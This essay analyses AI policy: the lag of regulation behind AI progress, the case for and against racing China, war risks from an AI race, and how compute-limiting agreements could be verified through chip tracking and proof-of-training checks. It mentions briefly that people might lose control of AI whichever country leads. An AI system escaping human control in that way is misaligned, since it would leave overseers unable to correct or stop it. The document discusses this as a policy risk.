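Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. He points out that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take effect 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the entire race from automated engineering to superhuman science lasts in Gan's calibration.

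SAFE partly deals with the delay by giving the commerce secretary emergency power to halt dangerous models almost immediately. But officials would have to recognise the danger first. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

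Officials who can't judge whether a model is aligned can still check when a waiting period began or how many chips a company used for research. Blocking a model when its capabilities outgrow its safeguards requires much harder judgements, and Lifland prefers caps on research computing. However, simple rules can be poorly targeted. A 90-day wait delays safe and dangerous models equally, and a cap on computing power doesn't limit the gains from a discovery that makes the same chips twice as productive.

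Too much caution also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and AI might bring similar cures sooner. If a regulator delays a safe medical system for a year, many people may die as a result. This is a reason to limit the speed of research that makes AI more capable while leaving companies free to use existing models, as Amodei's proposal and SB 27 both try to do.

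### The case for racing China

A US law can't bind Chinese developers. If China is determined to build superintelligence, American restraint might give it the lead without making anyone safer. The first country to succeed could gain a lasting military advantage, and an authoritarian government could use aligned AI to make its power permanent. A country that stays ahead can at least choose to use some of its lead to work on safety.

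This argument has influential supporters. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and gives this as one reason to reject a complete pause.

The longer the American lead over China, the more American companies can slow down without falling behind. A rule that delays them by four months would leave them three months ahead if their lead is seven months, but would put them behind if it is only three. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of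 slowdown, far longer than the lead, and therefore requires an agreement with China.

Racing also makes sense only if the other country is likely to race anyway. In Carlsmith's earlier example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the country waits and its competitor rushes with probability *p*, the risk is 10% + 50% × *p*. Rushing is safer only if *p* is above 80%.

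The threshold falls if the country also fears its competitor's victory for political reasons. Suppose it considers surviving under the competitor's domination half as bad as extinction. The competitor's success then counts as an 80% loss (the 60% chance of extinction plus half of the remaining 40%), and rushing becomes the better choice when *p* is above about 57%. People who agree about the technical danger can therefore disagree about racing because they fear China's government to different degrees or have different beliefs about its plans.

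### Why a race between states endangers both

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States shouldn't race because it might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI whichever country was ahead. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American rush could provoke the competition it was meant to win, which would raise *p* in the calculation above.

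War could become more likely because neither country could measure the other's strength. AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so both governments might believe they would win. Each might also have secretly compromised the other's computer systems before a crisis. If one country feared that the other's AI would soon find its submarines or stop its missiles, it might attack while its nuclear weapons were still a deterrent. A government that was falling behind might let AI make launch decisions to save time.

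Some experts doubt that AI would give any country such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. If they are right, war is less likely. Winning the race is also worth less, which weakens the case for taking large risks to win it.

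Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. This plan directly addresses the uncertainty about *p*, but the pause uses up part of the American lead during the talks. The pause also gives China a reason to prolong the talks if it can keep working secretly.

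### What verification would need

Each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping an agreement. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree to it. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

Earlier treaties relied on objects that inspectors could count. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent years outside a Soviet missile factory checking what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers. A hundred thousand of them use over 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes, so a large data centre is hard to hide.

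| What to measure | Who could measure it | How cheating would show | How a cheater might avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | Inspectors with access to chip makers' records | Data centres report fewer chips than makers sold | Smuggling or secret factories |
| Power and heat at large sites | Each country's satellites and intelligence agencies | A site appears that nobody declared | Spreading the work over many small sites |
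| Work done on declared chips | Joint inspectors using records from the chips | The records don't match the declared work | Tampering with chips or disguising research as customer use |
| Abilities of new models | Testers from both countries | A model is better than its declared computing power can explain | Keeping the best model secret |

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and steps it used. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training and see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. They would need to do this on secure equipment that both countries trusted, so that they couldn't steal the model.

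Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a country secretly uses 2% of its declared chips for forbidden training. If inspectors choose 150 declared chips at random, and each check is conclusive, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips. But they can only sample chips they know about, so a country that kept 2% of its chips at a secret site could pass every inspection.

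Keeping track of chips is already difficult. At congressional hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware that the company's chips were reaching China through Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips sent to Megaspeed. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Mowshowitz supports to restrain China, would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. That would help with new chips, but those already sold would remain hard to trace.

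Inspectors would also have to find a violation before the cheater had gained a decisive lead. Hidden training on 100,000 chips might take months, which would give inspectors time to discover it through satellite images, informers and sales records. A rule against using AI to improve AI would be much harder to verify, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers and to run a model for forbidden research. Inspectors would need detailed records of how each country's companies use their own models, and neither government has yet agreed to provide them.
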